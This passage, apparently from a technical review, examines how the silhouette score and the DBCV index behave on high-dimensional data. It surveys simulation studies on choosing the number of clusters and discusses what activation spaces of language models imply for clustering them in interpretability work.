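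This holds for a curve in any number of dimensions. If activation vectors moved steadily along a curve as prompts got longer, and little else varied, k-means would cut the curve into short, medium and long prompts, with an ASW above 0.5. Random variation away from the curve would lower the ASW, as it does for real clusters.

### A single round cloud

A round Gaussian cloud has no clusters either, but in high dimension its score is close to zero. Suppose the cloud has variance 1 in each of p dimensions, and cut it in half through the centre. Along the direction of the cut, the mean of each half is √(2/π) = 0.80 from the middle, so the two means are D = 1.60 apart. The total variance in each half is close to p. For small values of D²/T, the two-cluster formula from the previous section reduces to D²/(4T), so

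ASW ≈ (8/π)/(4p) = 0.64/p.

That is 0.0064 for 100 dimensions and 0.00016 for 4,096. These values assume many more points than dimensions. With fewer points, k-means can find a direction in which the sample is unusually spread out by chance, and the score will be somewhat higher.

Two real clusters with centres 10 apart in 4,096 dimensions had an ASW of 0.006, which is close to zero but about 40 times the score of a single cloud. An unbroken line, which has no clusters, scores 100 times higher than the two real clusters. No fixed cut-off can accept the real clusters and reject both the cloud and the line, so a score needs to be compared with that of a structureless reference.

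Most data lie between a line and a round cloud. If one direction accounts for a small share of the total variance, cutting the cloud in two across that direction gives a silhouette score of about 0.64 times that share. If the direction accounts for half of the variance, and the rest is spread thinly over thousands of other directions, the score is about 0.25. A single dominant direction can therefore give a cloud with no clusters a much higher score than the real clusters in the example.

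### DBCV: measuring gaps

Density-based clustering instead defines a cluster as a region of any shape where points are dense, surrounded by a region where they are sparse. DBSCAN, the best-known algorithm of this kind, links points that have enough neighbours within a set distance and labels isolated points as noise. Moulavi, Jaskowiak and colleagues (2014) proposed an index for judging such clusters, called DBCV, in *Density-Based Clustering Validation*.

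1. For each point, compute a core distance, which is small if the point has close neighbours in its own cluster. If the cluster has n points in d dimensions, and r₁, r₂, … are the distances from the point to the other n − 1 members, the core distance is [(r₁⁻ᵈ + r₂⁻ᵈ + …)/(n − 1)]^(−1/d).
2. For each pair of points, take the largest of three numbers: the distance between them and their two core distances. This is their mutual reachability distance. It keeps points in sparse regions from counting as close to anything.
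3. Within each cluster, build a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the points with the smallest total length, using mutual reachability distances. Then drop the points that have only one link.
4. The longest remaining link is the cluster's sparseness. The shortest mutual reachability distance from one of its remaining points to a remaining point of any other cluster is its separation.
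5. The cluster's score is (separation − sparseness) divided by the larger of the two. DBCV is the average of these scores weighted by cluster size, with noise points counting as 0.

The last formula has the same form as the silhouette width and also ranges from −1 to 1. But DBCV compares the widest gap inside a cluster with the narrowest gap between that cluster and any other, whereas the silhouette compares two average distances.

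A ring of 100 evenly spaced points around a tight cluster of another 100 has a DBCV of 0.83 and an ASW of 0.39. In two dimensions, every ring point has a core distance of R√(12/101), or 0.34R, where R is the ring's radius. Neighbouring points are closer than that, so all the links in the ring's tree have this length. The separation between the ring and the central cluster is R, so the ring scores 0.66, while the central cluster scores almost 1. If we cut the ring into arcs, the gap between neighbouring arcs is hardly wider than the gaps inside them, so the arcs score much lower than the whole ring. A straight line cut in half scores close to 0 for the same reason.

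DBCV therefore avoids both errors on these simple shapes and on the spirals, where Beer and colleagues found a DBCV of 0.55 for the true groups and −0.96 for the k-means partitions. But like the ASW, DBCV is undefined for a single cluster.

Moulavi and colleagues tested DBCV by generating many partitions with density-based algorithms and checking how well the highest-scoring one matched the true groups. On four two-dimensional data sets with irregular shapes, the partitions chosen by DBCV had an adjusted Rand index of 0.74 to 0.99, compared with 0.19 to 0.72 for those chosen by the silhouette. The silhouette often selected partitions that broke the true shapes into many small pieces, as it does with the ring. On seven real data sets with 4 to 60 features, DBCV did better on six, but usually by less than 0.1. The algorithms that generated the partitions share DBCV's definition of a cluster.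 *An efficient density-based clustering algorithm using reverse nearest neighbour* (2018) also reports that DBCV did better than the silhouette with such algorithms, and calls this unsurprising.

DBCV is also fragile because it relies on the widest and narrowest gaps. One misplaced point can create a very long link inside its assigned cluster and a very short gap to the cluster it really belongs to. In a test with two half-moons, Beer and colleagues found that DBCV fell to −1, the worst possible value, when only 2 of the 50 points in each cluster had the wrong label. They also found that the score can depend on the order of the points. Many mutual reachability distances are exactly equal, as in the ring, so there may be several minimum spanning trees, and different trees drop different points. On some benchmarks, shuffling the data produced scores with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

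### DBCV in high dimension

When d is large, the core distance is almost the same as the distance to the nearest neighbour. Moulavi and colleagues wanted to avoid this, because an estimate based on a single neighbour is less robust than one that reflects all the points in a cluster. But raising 1/r to the power d gives the closest points more weight as d grows. In a cluster of 1,000 points with 4,096 coordinates, the core distance is at most 0.2 percent larger than the distance to the nearest neighbour.

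A common implementation of DBCV, in the Python library hdbscan, also has a numerical problem because it raises 1/r to the power d directly. A user, bapierro (2024), reported in *Validity index computation overflows in all-points-core-distance calculation* that the result can be too large for the computer to store. With 4,096 coordinates, a distance of 0.5 gives a number with more than 1,200 digits, which the computer treats as infinite, and the core distance comes out as 0. If all the distances are 2 or more, every term rounds to 0, and the code again sets the core distances to 0. In both cases the index no longer includes the density estimate, and the code gives no error message. bapierro proposes working with logarithms, which avoids the problem.

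Distance concentration keeps DBCV low even when it is calculated correctly. For the two clusters in 4,096 dimensions with centres 10 apart and 1,000 points in each, practically all the distances lie between 85 and 97. Sparseness and separation therefore lie in that range too, so DBCV must fall between about −0.12 and 0.12 for any partition. With centres 64 apart, DBCV is still below 0.2, similar to the ASW of 0.18. Moulavi and colleagues used squared distances in their tests, which would roughly double such small values, but hdbscan uses ordinary distances by default.

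Few published tests use high-dimensional data. Beer and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by adding coordinates that were 0 for every point. Most indices were unaffected, but adding zeros doesn't change any distances, so the test can't show how distance concentration affects the indices. Their benchmarks are more informative. For each data set, they scored the true groups with each index, then measured how strongly the index correlated with the adjusted Rand index over about ten partitions, including the true groups and two random labelings. The table also gives the results for DISCO, their own index.

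| Data | Coordinates | ASW of true groups | DBCV of true groups | Correlation, silhouette | Correlation, DBCV | Correlation, DISCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of 20 objects | 16,384 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Artificial clusters (Synth_high) | 100 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Artificial clusters (Synth_low) | 100 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Scanned digits | 64 | 0.17 | −0.38 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
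| Pen-drawn digits | 16 | 0.17 | −0.77 | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.44 |
| Two unequal classes (htru2) | 8 | 0.55 | −0.99 | 0.64 | −0.35 | 0.37 |

DBCV did best on the data sets with the most coordinates and worst on those with the fewest, so the number of coordinates doesn't determine how well it performs. The artificial clusters have empty space around them by design. The photographs show each object from a series of angles, so the images of one object should lie along a curve, and neighbouring views are similar enough to form an unbroken chain. The digits and the two unequal classes probably have points between the groups, and a few of those are enough to ruin a score based on the narrowest gap. The correlations are rough because they rest on few partitions, some of which DBCV couldn't score.

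DISCO uses the silhouette formula with a different distance. To measure the distance between two points, it finds the path through the data whose longest step is shortest and takes the length of that step. The distance between points on opposite sides of a ring therefore depends on how closely the points are spaced along the ring. DISCO still averages over points, so a few wrong labels lower the score only gradually. It was more consistent than DBCV on these six data sets, but the plain silhouette had the higher correlation on the last three.

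Schlake and Beecks (2025), in *Arbitrary Shaped Clustering Validation on the Test Bench*, compared 11 indices on artificial clusters of irregular shape in 2 to 20 dimensions. DBCV selected good partitions in most settings, but did worse at 10 dimensions and when there were many outliers. They were surprised that the silhouette also did well across dimensions, with the same dip at 10, and suspected that some of the generated clusters might be compact. The table supports this. Its two artificial data sets come from the same generator, and their true groups have an ASW of about 0.5, which is higher than rings and spirals reach. The dip at 10 dimensions could be chance, since there were only three data sets per setting.

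DBCV seems to work nearly as well as the silhouette on round clusters. In *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited*, Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025) generated 16,177 data sets with 2 to 200 dimensions, all with round clusters, and ran eight clustering algorithms on each. The silhouette picked the best available partition in 57.2 percent of cases, the highest rate of the 26 indices, and DBCV did so in 54.5 percent. Campello co-invented DBCV, though the benchmark ranked the silhouette above it. Every added dimension in these data helped to separate the clusters, as in the favourable two-Gaussian case, so the results provide little evidence about clusters that differ in only a few of thousands of directions.

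## What simulations found about dimension, noise and the choice of k

In a simulation, the researcher sets the number of clusters and can then count how often that number gets the highest ASW. Several groups have done this in up to 1,000 dimensions. Their results appear to contradict each other because the groups placed their clusters different distances apart.

### Scores and accuracy can move in opposite directions

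Tomašev and Radovanović generated data sets of 10,000 points in 2 to 300 dimensions, with 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 Gaussian clusters that were either well separated or overlapping. They made ten data sets for each combination and ran k-means ten times on each. Then they computed the silhouette and 16 other internal measures for both the true clusters and the k-means partitions.

The ASW of the true clusters rose with dimension, but the ASW of the k-means partitions fell, especially when the clusters overlapped. The partitions' adjusted Rand index (ARI) improved over the same range, meaning that they matched the true clusters more closely even as their silhouette scores dropped. A likely reason is that in two or three dimensions k-means can cut even a single continuous cloud of points into compact pieces with a fair score, whereas in hundreds of dimensions such pieces score close to zero.

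Tomašev and Radovanović warn that scores for data of different dimensions can differ simply because the dimensions do. If the ASW is 0.4 in a 50-dimensional projection and 0.1 in the full activation space, the projection didn't necessarily give the better partition.

### Powell's case for high dimensions

Powell objected that an analyst choosing k needs the score at the true k to exceed the scores at neighbouring values, not just to be high. Powell therefore measured sensitivity, which for the silhouette is the ASW at the true k minus the higher of the ASWs at k − 1 and k + 1. The ASW at the true k could rise with dimension and still become useless for choosing k if the ASWs at neighbouring values rose faster.

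The experiment covered 24 indices and 11 dimensions from 5 to 350, with 100 data sets per setting. Each data set had five Gaussian clusters of about 200 points, with a variance of 1 in every coordinate. Powell ran k-means for a few values of k around five. When k was five, k-means recovered the true clusters every time.

The silhouette became more sensitive as dimension increased. Of the 24 indices, only the C index became noticeably less sensitive. The results were similar when the standard deviation varied between 0.5 and 1.5 across coordinates. Powell concluded that distance concentration doesn't prevent these indices from finding the number of clusters. This matters more because two alternatives, which test whether each cluster looks Gaussian or has a single peak, are known to get considerably worse in high dimensions.

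This is good evidence that a large number of coordinates does no harm by itself. But Powell drew every coordinate of each cluster centre independently from a uniform distribution between −10 and 10, so the typical distance between centres grew from 18 in 5 dimensions to 153 in 350, while the standard deviation of the clusters along any one direction stayed at 1. With these numbers, the two-Gaussian formula gives an ASW of 0.83 for a typical pair of clusters in any number of dimensions.

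The peak at five clusters can also be calculated. In high dimension, the five centres are all about equally far apart. Merging two clusters halves the silhouette widths of their points, and splitting one cluster in two reduces the widths of its points to almost zero. Either mistake lowers the ASW from 0.83 to about 0.66, so the peak is easy to see. In 5 dimensions the peak is often less clear, because two random centres sometimes land close together. The standard deviation of the squared distance between two centres is 53 percent of the mean in 5 dimensions and 6 percent in 350.

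If the separation doesn't grow with dimension, the peak in the silhouette score almost disappears. For five clusters with centres 10 apart in 4,096 dimensions, the same calculation gives a peak of 0.006, and the score falls by about 0.001 on either side. Powell didn't test this case.

### A few stray points

Powell also scattered noise points uniformly through the space. At a noise level of 1 percent, six indices, not including the silhouette, still found five clusters in more than 80 percent of data sets at every dimension. At 10 percent, every index fell to about 20 percent accuracy or less, in both low and high dimensions. Powell took this to mean that noise is a separate problem that high dimension doesn't make worse.

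A rough calculation suggests why ten noise points can matter so much. In high dimension, a noise point is about as far from every cluster as the clusters are from each other, so it doesn't clearly belong to any of them. If k is six, k-means can reduce its total squared distance most by putting all the noise points into a separate cluster, whose centre lies near the middle of the space. This removes the outliers from the five real clusters, and the ASW rises from about 0.81 to 0.82. With 10 percent noise, it rises from 0.69 to 0.75.

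Six clusters would be a sensible answer here, because five are exactly right and the sixth contains the leftover noise points, but Powell's count treats it as an error. An analyst who reported six kinds of activation vector would still be wrong about one of them, and the average silhouette width would not show which. Rousseeuw's plot would, because the noise points have silhouette widths near zero.

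### Irrelevant features

Most coordinates of an activation vector may be irrelevant to the distinction a researcher is looking for. Powell simulated this by making 10 or 50 percent of the features irrelevant, drawing their values uniformly between −10 and 10. Accuracy was generally low with few dimensions, but it improved for every index as the number of dimensions grew, even when half of the features were irrelevant.

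Powell's results also depend on the design of the simulation. Powell chose the irrelevant features separately for each cluster, so a feature that was noise in one cluster could be tightly concentrated in another. The number of informative features also grew in proportion to the total. Under these conditions, the expected ASW of the true clusters is about 0.29 in any dimension. Adding dimensions only makes the distances less variable, which makes the clusters easier to find.

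In *Recovering the number of clusters in data sets with noise features*, de Amorim and Hennig (2015) generated 200 data sets of 1,000 points each, with two to five Gaussian clusters and 8 to 20 informative features, then added uniform noise features that were uninformative for all clusters. They ran k-means 100 times for each k from 2 to 20, kept the best run, and chose the k with the highest ASW. They also tried Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. The table shows how often each version found the true k.

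| Noise features added | Squared Euclidean distance | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| Half as many as informative features | 65.5% | 79.5% |
| As many as informative features | 55.0% | 74.5% |

In data with at most 40 dimensions, adding enough noise features to double the total made the usual method fail almost half the time. Many of the failures were large overestimates. When the method chose the wrong k in the last row, its average error was about one and a half times the true k.

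Preprocessing caused part of the damage. De Amorim and Hennig rescaled every feature to the same range. The uniform noise features fill that range evenly, whereas the Gaussian informative features have most of their values near the middle, so after rescaling each noise feature added roughly five times as much variance within the clusters as an informative one. Manhattan distance doesn't square the differences and was less affected. They also tested ways of giving less weight to features that vary a lot within clusters, and the best of these found the true k in 78.5 percent of the data sets in the last row.

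### Why the highest score can merge real clusters

Rousseeuw argued for choosing the *k* with the highest average silhouette width (ASW) because merging two natural clusters increases *a*, a point's mean distance to the rest of its own cluster. But merging can also increase *b*, its mean distance to the nearest other cluster, because the nearest remaining cluster is further away. Batool and Hennig call this a general pitfall of the ASW.

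Three clusters are enough to work out when it happens. Suppose two of them are near each other and the third is further away. Take the mean distance within a cluster as the unit. Let N be the mean distance between points of the two near clusters, and F the mean distance from either of them to the points of the far one. While the clusters are separate, points in the near pair have a width of 1 − 1/N. Merging the pair raises their b from N to F, and the scores of the far cluster stay the same. If the smaller of the near clusters has a share q of the pair's points, the merged partition has the higher ASW whenever

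F > N × [1 + 2q(1 − q)(N − 1)].

The table gives the value of F above which merging raises the score.

| N | Width before merging | Equal sizes | Smaller cluster has 10% of the pair | Smaller cluster has 1% of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.88 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 2.36 | 2.04 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 15.0 | 8.60 | 5.40 |

Weakly separated clusters are easily merged because N is close to 1, so a third cluster needs to be only slightly further away. Small clusters are easily merged even when they are well separated. If a cluster has 1 percent of the pair's points, merging it barely changes a for the other 99 percent, and their silhouette scores all rise because b is larger.

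This affects high-dimensional data in particular. The earlier pair of clusters, with centres 64 apart in 4,096 dimensions, was very well separated, but its N is only 1.22. If a third cluster of the same size is added with its centre more than about 84 from the other two, ASW will be highest for two clusters instead of three.

In Powell's high-dimensional data, all five clusters were about equally far apart, so F was close to N and merging clusters could not raise the score. Groups of activation vectors may well be nested, with Spanish and Portuguese prompts nearer to each other than to computer code, for instance. In that case, F is larger than N.

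### When the best k is at the edge of the range

The ASW is undefined for k = 1, so a maximum at k = 2 is ambiguous. The data may contain two clusters, several clusters that the best partition merges into two, or no clusters. The unbroken line, for example, had no clusters but scored highest when cut in two.

A distant outlier can also make the silhouette score highest at two clusters. Batool and Hennig explain that the best partition may then have the outlier in one cluster and everything else in the other, because separating the real clusters would give their points a much nearer neighbouring cluster. Less extreme outliers do less harm, depending on the algorithm. When they added one or two outliers to data with five clear clusters, standard hierarchical methods, which build clusters by joining smaller ones, gave each outlier its own cluster and left the five intact, while k-means split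 real clusters.

If the score is highest at the upper end of the search range, such as k = 20 in a search from 2 to 20, the range determines the reported number of clusters. The score may still be rising, so the analyst needs to extend the range until the score falls. It must fall eventually, because it is 0 when every point is its own cluster. But a peak inside the range can also be wrong. Teng and colleagues searched up to k = 20 on data forming three concentric rings, and the score was highest at k = 15.

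### Unequal groups in networks

Teng and colleagues used networks to test the effects of group size and weak separation, so their results apply only partly to activation vectors. They divided 240 or 600 nodes into three or eight groups and linked pairs at random, with a higher probability within groups than between them. They set the distance between two nodes to 0 if the nodes were linked and 1 if they were not. They found the groups with spectral clustering, which runs k-means on coordinates derived from the network's links, and chose the k between 2 and 20 with the highest ASW.

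In the unequal networks, one group had 80 percent of the nodes when there were three groups, and 65 percent when there were eight. The table shows how often the method found the right k in 200 runs with 240 nodes, when the probability of a link within a group was 0.6.

| Probability of a link between groups | Three equal groups | Three unequal groups | Eight equal groups | Eight unequal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
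| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 11% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 9% | 13% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

With equal groups, the method worked well until the separation became too weak for groups of 30 nodes. With unequal groups, it almost always failed, usually by choosing too few groups. Weak separation between one pair of groups could also make it fail. In networks with three equal groups, Teng and colleagues raised the link probability between one pair of groups to 0.4 and kept it at 0.05 for the other pairs. The method never found three groups in networks of 240 nodes, but it always did in networks of 600.

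Merging can't fully explain the failures with unequal groups, though Teng and colleagues attribute them to merging and say it raises the score. In the first row of the table, the mean distance is 0.4 within groups and 0.9 between them, so the true partition should score about 0.54 and the one that merges the two small groups about 0.50. If the method still chose k = 2, spectral clustering probably didn't produce the true partition at k = 3, so the ASW couldn't select it.

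Finding the right k didn't guarantee the right groups either. With 600 nodes in three unequal groups, the method chose k = 3 more than half the time in five settings. The median ARI in those settings was only between 0.25 and 0.4, because the method put nodes from the small groups in the large one.

The networks most like activation data are those in which every pair of nodes is linked and the links vary in strength, since every pair of activation vectors has a distance. The method did much better on these networks. When all links within groups were stronger than all links between groups, it found the right k and the right groups every time, even when one group had 80 percent of the nodes. When the strengths overlapped, it again tended to merge the small groups.

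### How often the highest ASW finds the right k

Batool and Hennig ran the broadest of these tests on ordinary data points, with nine kinds of data and 500 data sets of each. They combined the ASW with several clustering algorithms, including k-means and Ward's hierarchical method. For comparison, they fitted mixtures of Gaussians and chose k with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters. The table shows how often each combination found the true k.

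| Data | Dimensions | True k | k-means, ASW | Ward, ASW | Gaussian mixture, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round Gaussians | 2 | 2 | 92% | 86% | 99% |
| Round Gaussians | 2 | 3 | 39% | 30% | 91% |
| Mixed shapes | 2 | 4 | 0.2% | 0% | 53% |
| Mostly skewed shapes | 2 | 5 | 65% | 99% | 37% |
| Six different shapes | 2 | 6 | 35% | 48% | 4% |
| Gaussians with correlated coordinates | 5 | 5 | 28% | 100% | 100% |
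| Simulated gene activity | 60 | 7 | 47% | 100% | 24% |
| Clusters along one direction | 500 | 10 | 21% | 100% | 0% |
| Gaussians, 100 informative coordinates | 1,000 | 3 | 69% | 100% | 100% |

The worst result is in two dimensions (third row), where no algorithm combined with the ASW found four clusters in more than 0.6 percent of runs. The k-means partitions into four clusters had an average ASW of 0.67 and an ARI of 0.82. The partitions the ASW selected instead had an ASW of 0.76, which counts as strong structure on the textbook scale, but their ARI was only 0.32.

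High dimension caused no problem in the last two rows, at least for Ward's method, but these clusters were very far apart. The true clusters in 1,000 dimensions had an ASW of 0.573. By the two-Gaussian formula, the squared distance between their centres was about nine times the total variance within a cluster, so the 900 uninformative coordinates did little to hide the separation.

The k-means column is the most relevant to interpretability research, where k-means is a common choice. Its failures in 500 dimensions came from k-means rather than the ASW. Even when Batool and Hennig supplied the correct k and used 100 random starts, the k-means partitions had an average ARI of 0.77, while Ward's method recovered the clusters perfectly. A search over k can only choose among the partitions that the algorithm finds, so it's worth running a second algorithm before trusting the k that the ASW selects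 with k-means.

Searching more thoroughly for a high ASW can produce less accurate clusters. Batool and Hennig wrote an algorithm, OSil, that moves one point at a time to whichever cluster raises the ASW most. On the gene data with k fixed at seven, it recovered the clusters almost perfectly, with an ASW of 0.242. When k was not fixed, it found partitions that scored 0.255, often with only two clusters, and the average ARI dropped from 0.999 to 0.230. Batool and Hennig were surprised that on several kinds of data, maximising the ASW did relatively better with k fixed than with k unknown, since people mostly use the ASW to choose k.

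They also proved that the ASW meets three requirements that other researchers had proposed for measures of clustering quality:

- Multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the score unchanged.
- Shrinking distances within clusters and stretching distances between them never lowers the score of the partition.
- For any partition, apart from a single cluster or all single points, there is some set of distances that gives it the highest score.

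These properties rule out some badly behaved measures, but they don't show how often the best-scoring partition is the true one. The second property allows the change to raise the score of a different partition even more. The proof of the third property, for clusters with at least two points each, sets every distance within a cluster to 1 and every distance between clusters to 2, a uniformity that is rare in real data. The chosen partition then scores 0.5 and all others score less.

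### With k known, does the best score give the right groups?

Gagolewski and colleagues set k to the number of groups in the experts' labels, so their search didn't have to choose it. They started from about 100 candidate partitions per data set and repeatedly moved single points between clusters, which took about three months of computing time. When a data set had several expert labellings, they scored the result against the one it fitted best.

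The partitions with the highest ASW had a mean ARI of 0.44 across the 62 data sets. K-means averaged 0.50, Gaussian mixtures 0.63, and Genie, a hierarchical algorithm that Gagolewski and colleagues had developed themselves, 0.78. So an analyst who already knew k would, on average, have matched the experts better by accepting the k-means result than by searching for a higher silhouette score.

Batool and Hennig had better results with k fixed, probably because most of their clusters were compact, whereas many of these benchmarks contain curved shapes. A much simpler index did well on these benchmarks. It measures the share of each point's 25 nearest neighbours that belong to the same cluster as the point, and the partitions that maximised it had an average ARI of 0.71. Like DBCV, it can give a high score to a long or curved group.

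## What activation spaces look like, and what preprocessing does to the score

The ASW of a grouping of activation vectors depends on how much of the variance separates the groups and how the rest is spread. Researchers have measured some of these properties in language models. But most analysts transform the vectors before clustering them, and a common transformation can raise the ASW of the same partition from almost 0 to almost 0.9.

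### How many dimensions activations occupy

Most published figures are for intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point among its close neighbours. It is 1 for points along a curve, even if the curve winds through a space with thousands of dimensions. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r^d, so the distance must grow by a factor of 2^(1/d) to include twice as many neighbours. That factor is 2 on a line but only 1.035 in 20 dimensions. Estimators use this relationship to calculate d from how fast neighbour distances grow.

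*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) estimated intrinsic dimension across the layers of 28 models, using the last token's activation vector in multiple-choice questions. The dimension typically rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and fell again, with values of about 5 to 38 in spaces with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) found peaks of 19 to 22 in six smaller models, or 1 to 3 percent of the number of coordinates. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) studied the tokens within a single prompt instead, and also found a peak in the early to middle layers.

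These figures suggest that activation vectors have nowhere near thousands of independent coordinates. But how much distances concentrate depends on the participation ratio, which intrinsic dimension doesn't determine. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but it can bend through enough directions to have a participation ratio in the hundreds. Intrinsic dimension describes a point's immediate surroundings, while a and b are distances averaged over whole clusters.

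The estimates may also be inaccurate. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the usual estimators underestimate the true dimension, and that the error grows as the dimension increases. They also prove that the true dimension can't rise from layer to layer, because each layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, and such a map can't turn a curve into a surface. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers of almost every network, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which they tested on 10,000 prompts. They conclude that the estimates don't track the true dimension, even in relative terms.

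The argument applies most directly to image networks, where each layer computes its output from the previous layer's vector alone. In a language model, attention also brings in information from other tokens, so the last token's vector can gain dimensions from one layer to the next. The silhouette score depends on how distances behave in the given sample, and the participation ratio is a better guide to that.

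The sample size limits the estimated participation ratio, however, as mentioned earlier. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* gives an approximate rule, which for fully observed activation vectors reduces to

1/(estimated ratio) ≈ 1/(number of prompts) + 1/(true ratio).

With 200 prompts, the usual formula gives 67 when the true ratio is 100. It is biased because it includes products that pair a prompt with itself. The paper's corrected estimator averages only over products of different prompts.

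### Groups of words, and circles

Some activation vectors clearly form groups. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) used sets of 10,000 noun tokens from Wikipedia, each in a different context, and varied the number of different nouns per set from 1 to 10,000. For a noun that occurred m times in a set, it measured the share of each occurrence's m − 1 nearest neighbours that were the same noun. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, this share was close to 1 however many different nouns the set contained.

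When the share is exactly 1, every distance used to compute a is smaller than every distance used to compute b, so a partition by word gives every point a positive silhouette width, though not necessarily a large one. In the last layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied sets, still about a thousand times the share expected by chance.

An analyst who clusters last-token vectors may therefore recover only the last word of each prompt. Ending every prompt with the same token removes this grouping. The word groups also distort estimates of intrinsic dimension. In ordinary text, nouns had a higher estimate than prepositions, but the order reversed when Osman and colleagues matched the samples at 25 words with 400 occurrences each. An estimator measures variation within a word if it uses fewer neighbours than the word has occurrences, and variation between words if it uses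 many more.

Mabrok instead models each layer's activation vectors as a single connected surface, which would have no separate groups. The low intrinsic dimensions and smooth curvature that Mabrok measured are consistent with this model. But these are local measurements, and they would look much the same if the surface were in several pieces.

Other concepts lie along curves. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Its experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in a line of text along a curve that bends through several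 dimensions.

The character count is close to a continuum, and cutting an unbroken curve into pieces can give an ASW above 0.5. The months are separate points on their circle, so a partition into twelve would be correct, but that partition gets the highest ASW only if the vectors vary little apart from the month. If most of the variance instead comes from the rest of the prompt and is spread over many other directions, the ASW is roughly (B − A)/(4T). Here T is the total variance from the rest of the prompt, and A and B are the mean squared distances on the circle from a point to its own cluster and to the nearest other cluster. The table gives the average of B − A for a circle of radius R.

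| Partition of the twelve months | B − A, in units of R² |
|---|---|
| 12 single months | 0.27 |
| 4 groups of three | 1.05 |
| 3 groups of four | 1.40 |
| 2 half-years | 1.66 |

All four scores are small, but splitting the year into two halves scores about six times as high as splitting it into twelve months. An analyst who keeps the k with the highest ASW would report two clusters, and the score would not show that the points form a circle.

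### Large coordinates and unequal directions

Language model activations are also anisotropic, meaning they spread unequally across directions, often because of a handful of coordinates. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that a few coordinates, often just one to three, dominate cosine similarity and Euclidean distance between activation vectors. These were not the coordinates that mattered most for the models' behaviour.

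A large coordinate with the same value for every prompt doesn't affect Euclidean distances, but it pushes every cosine similarity towards 1. If the coordinate varies from prompt to prompt, it lowers the ASW of any groups unrelated to it, as in the earlier example where one coordinate held half of the variance.

Isotropic data, which spread equally in all directions, can contain clusters. Four tight clusters at the corners of a square spread equally in both directions, and their ASW is near 1. Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that clusters can't exist in isotropic data, because a high silhouette score needs small distances within clusters, while by their derivation isotropy needs all distances to be large. The derivation leaves out a term that corrects for overall scale, as they acknowledge.

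A weaker version of the claim holds. The centres of k clusters differ along at most k − 1 directions, so if a space with hundreds of coordinates contains only a few tight clusters, most of the variance must lie in a few directions and the data will be strongly anisotropic. Anisotropy doesn't imply clusters, though, because a single stretched cloud is anisotropic too.

### A high score can come from the training objective

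Mickus and Attieh also ran an experiment in which they attached a linear classifier to embeddings, which are vectors that represent words or sentences, and adjusted the embeddings themselves for 1,000 steps so that the classifier predicted the labels better. They used four tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews and the parts of speech of words. On all four, the silhouette score of the labels rose during training while a standard measure of isotropy fell, and the correlations between the two ranged from −0.98 to −0.81.

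The correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two quantities that move steadily during training will correlate. The rise in the score is the useful result. A linear classifier works best when points with the same label sit close together and far from the others, so training it pulls those points into clusters. The score was measured on the points used in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether new texts would cluster equally well.

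A language model ends in a similar linear classifier, whose labels are the possible next tokens. Clusters in its last layers may therefore reflect the word the model is about to produce. This would fit Osman and colleagues' finding that activations group less by the current word in those layers.

In *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a system in which one language model passes a short series of vectors to another to help it reason. They deliberately changed the objective to encourage each position in the series to do a different job. With the positions as cluster labels, the silhouette score was 0.45 after training on a game in which the model combines numbers to reach a target. But the main directions of variation at one position captured, on average, 94 percent of the variance at another. The positions had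 different centres but varied around them in almost the same ways, a kind of redundancy that the silhouette score can't detect.

Adding a training penalty on vectors that point in similar directions raised the score to 0.99 and lowered the average overlap to 55 percent. With 16 vectors, accuracy on the game rose from 51.1 to 62.6 percent, so the separation seems to have helped there. The penalty made no systematic difference on school mathematics problems, and it made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Because the penalty directly pushes the clusters apart, the score of 0.99 mostly confirms that the penalty worked.

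### Centring, cosine distance and standardising

Centring subtracts the mean vector from every point. This moves the whole cloud without changing any Euclidean distance, so a, b and the ASW computed from them stay the same. It can change cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, because angles depend on where the origin is.

To see what cosine distance does, take two equal Gaussian clusters in high dimension with their centres D apart, on opposite sides of the origin. Each vector has a squared length of about T + D²/4. The inner product of two vectors averages D²/4 if they share a cluster and −D²/4 if they don't. This gives

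- a ≈ T / (T + D²/4),
- b ≈ (T + D²/2) / (T + D²/4),
- ASW ≈ D² / (2T + D²).

Squared Euclidean distance gives the same ASW, which is higher than the ASW from ordinary Euclidean distance. The table shows this for 4,096 coordinates with a variance of 1.

| Distance between centres | ASW, Euclidean | ASW, cosine or squared Euclidean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
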